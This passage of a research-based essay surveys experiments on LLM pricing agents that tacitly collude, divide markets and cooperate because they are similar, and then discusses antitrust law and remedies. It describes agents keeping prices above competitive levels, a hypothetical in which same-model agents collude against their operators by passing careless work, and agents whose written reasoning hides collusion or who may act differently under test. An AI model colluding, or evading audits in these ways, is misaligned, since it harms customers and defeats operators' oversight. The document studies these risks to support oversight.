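| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The all-GPT markets made little profit because in most runs their prices drifted far above the monopoly level and drove customers away. An authority that looked only at profits would have missed the high prices and might have thought the markets were competitive.

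Products in Lee's market weren't identical, so a seller that cut its price didn't capture all the customers. By Lee's demand formula, a seller that alone cut its price from 2.05 did best at about 1.60, which raised its profit from 0.20 to about 0.36 for one round. If the others responded by competing forever, its profit would then fall to 0.08 a round, and a δ of 0.56 would be enough to prevent the cut, compared with 0.75 for four sellers of identical goods.

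However, the sellers rarely punished undercutting. After round 30, Gemini agents lowered their price in response to only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude agents to 18%. DeepSeek agents benefited from this when paired with Gemini agents, charging 1.79 on average against Gemini's 1.85 and earning considerably more. Prices in many of these markets seem to have stayed high because the agents stopped changing them, rather than because threats held a cartel together. An operator that told its agent to try a lower price could probably have taken much of its rivals' business.

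Sellers can also divide a market instead of fixing its price. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which two firms run by GPT models each chose how much to make of two products. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. This lowers production costs but leaves customers with one seller for each product. *Institutional AI* (2026) used the same setting to test ways of preventing collusion.

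### When agents think alike

Agents built on the same model may also choose the same price without reacting to each other. Every Gemini agent in Lee's experiment opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have made under competition. Customers overpaid, but the sellers were worse off too, so this was more a shared mistake than collusion.

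Similarity can also give agents a reason to cooperate. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. The agent believes that if it changes its choice, its partner will make the same change with probability s. Switching from cooperation to defection then gains the agent 1 but loses it 2s on average, so cooperating is better whenever s is above one half. This threshold is the ratio of the cooperator's loss to the partner's gain, as in the donation game, but here cooperation requires no record and no future rounds. The reasoning is controversial because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

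*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested whether language models reason this way. Nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading a score, from 0% to 100%, for their similarity to the other player. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. With a score, six of the nine cooperated more as it rose, and always cooperated once it reached a threshold between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, but never at 100%.

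Gemini and Claude cooperated in much the same way when told that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which made it meaningless. Models also tended to overestimate their similarity. After reading each other's answers and explanations, they gave high similarity scores even on a difficult knowledge test where their answers often differed.

Two sellers that each decide whether to undercut the other face a prisoner's dilemma of this kind. If they trusted a high similarity score, they might keep prices up without seeing each other's past prices. This is conjecture, because the models in this experiment weren't setting prices, and cooperation became much harder with more than two players.

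Agents could also collude against their own operators. Suppose the website firm's agent has to approve the seller's security report, and both agents run on the same model. If each expects the other to accept careless work, both can save effort while the firm pays for a useless check. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* warns that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, but it didn't test this. The mutual false praise in the ALIGN experiments came from attackers the researchers had added, so it doesn't show that ordinary agents would do this on their own. An operator can also lose even if its agent is loyal. *Institutional AI* cites Affonso (2026), who found that platforms and sellers can independently learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents.

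### How easily collusion breaks down

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that collusion survives in experiments largely because the sellers are alike. The researchers' agents ran on a version of the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, and the prompts made some patient (discount factor δ = 0.95) and others short-sighted. The researchers ran most of the markets ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

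| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learner | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

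Prices fell when agents differed in patience, data or type of software, but differences in model size hardly mattered. Adding sellers also broke up collusion. Two agents took an average of 195 rounds to settle on a high price and four took 542, while five never did. The condition for sustaining collusion with identical goods would allow up to 20 sellers at δ = 0.95, so the five agents probably failed because they couldn't coordinate, not because they had too little to gain.

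The results are less reassuring for a stronger model. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. Prices were still 36% above the competitive level when one agent was short-sighted, and 42% above when one had less data. Mixing models from different developers isn't reliable protection either. Lee found no significant difference overall between mixed and single-model markets, and adding Gemini, which opened with the highest price, made some markets more collusive.

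A second objection is that the prompts encourage collusion. Fish and colleagues told their agents to maximise long-run profit, and Vending-Bench agents faced no penalty for price-fixing. But a firm would naturally ask for long-run profit, and Lee's agents kept prices high without any hint about coordination. The objection still has some force, because wording matters a great deal. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, their prices fell to 29% below the competitive level, so close to cost that honest sellers could hardly stay in business.

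Finally, these markets are much simpler than real ones. The number of sellers is fixed, so no newcomer can undercut them. Even the older results for learning programs are disputed, since some researchers think prices were high because the programs hadn't tried enough alternatives. However, Assad and colleagues (2024) found some evidence in a real market, among German petrol stations that had one local competitor. Profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

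New competitors might be the best protection against a cartel among AI agents, since an operator can copy a working seller almost for free. But measures that protect buyers from cheats can also protect a cartel. If buyers won't pay a newcomer more than cost for its first few checks, fewer newcomers will enter. Established sellers could also coordinate bad reviews to keep a discounter out.

### When a shared blacklist breaks the law

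Traders can use a blacklist to keep out discounters as well as cheats, and American antitrust law limits both uses. A single trader can usually choose whom to deal with, but when several traders agree to refuse someone, they form what lawyers call a group boycott, which may be illegal. Courts condemn some group boycotts without weighing their benefits and judge others by their effects on competition.

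A boycott of discounters belongs to the first group. In *United States v. General Motors* (1966), Chevrolet dealers in Los Angeles worked with the manufacturer to stop other dealers from selling cars through discount houses. Their associations hired investigators to buy cars from the discounters and find out which dealers had supplied them. The Supreme Court held that the joint effort was illegal in itself.

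A group can also break the law by punishing real misconduct. In the 1930s, American makers of women's clothing refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. Their guild had its own tribunals and fined members who broke its rules, much like the private legal systems that traders have used to punish fraud. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court called the guild an "extra-governmental agency" and ruled against it. The Court added that the boycott would have been illegal even if copying designs had been against the law.

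Later decisions are more tolerant. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a group of office-supply shops that bought goods together had expelled a member. The Court refused to condemn the expulsion automatically, because nobody had shown that the group had market power or controlled something competitors needed.

Sharing information carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on a punishment. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to warn each other about contractors who exploited fixed-price contracts by ordering more cement than their jobs required. Each maker remained free to decide what to do with the information.

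The lowest-risk register for AI agents would therefore publish facts, such as undelivered orders and unpaid awards, and let each buyer decide how to respond. These facts would still be enough to support the boycott in Greif's model, where merchants avoid a known cheat out of self-interest. No register should treat a low price as an offence. Stern judging is riskier because it gives a bad reputation to anyone who deals with an offender. If competing sellers adopted it as a common rule, it would look very much like an agreement to boycott. The risk would also grow with the register's importance, because exclusion from a register that every buyer consults could shut a seller out of the whole market.

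### Protecting outsiders

One remedy is to limit who sees which records. Honest buyers mainly need to know whether a seller delivers, while price-fixers need to know what it charges, so a register could publish delivery records and leave out prices. The US Department of Justice's settlement with the rental-software company RealPage took a similar approach by targeting the use of competitors' nonpublic data to set prices. Keppo and colleagues regard their results on unequal data as support for this approach. However, a register can't hide prices that anyone can work out from payments on a public blockchain.

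Hiding prices could also slow competition between simpler programs. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that conventional learning programs reached competitive prices much faster when they used their rivals' prices than when they learned only from their own profits. Language models, by contrast, could keep prices high in one common arrangement, where they set a price every round from a full history that included their rivals' prices. They moved towards competition when they worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only every 25 rounds. These arrangements differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from seeing rivals' prices.

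Bichler and colleagues point out that outside audits would have to examine these arrangements as well as the model and prompt. Reading an agent's reasoning isn't enough. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models and found that the one whose written reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions still charged more than the competitive price. Lee's word counts lead to a similar conclusion. DeepSeek agents mentioned collusion in 34% of their notes, more often than Claude or Gemini agents, yet colluded much less. GPT agents hardly ever mentioned it and charged the most. An auditor would learn more by running the agent in a simulated market and measuring its prices, although an agent that recognises the test might behave differently.

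Operator liability would give firms a reason to prevent collusion before an auditor finds it. It is easiest to apply when agents have emailed each other about prices. Tacit collusion is harder to penalize because there may be no agreement to prove, and because the seller that raises prices isn't always the one that profits most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini pushed prices up but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when paired with either. A rule that punished only the seller that pushed prices up would miss the sellers that gained most.

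Telling an agent not to collude may not be enough to satisfy such a rule. The instruction worked on GPT-5-mini in Keppo and colleagues' tests, but *Institutional AI* found that a prohibition in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. The sellers in a cartel have no reason to supply that enforcement. Their customers do, but a buyer that pays nine cents for a security check may not know that the price would be lower without collusion, and may be unable to find out who operates the sellers.
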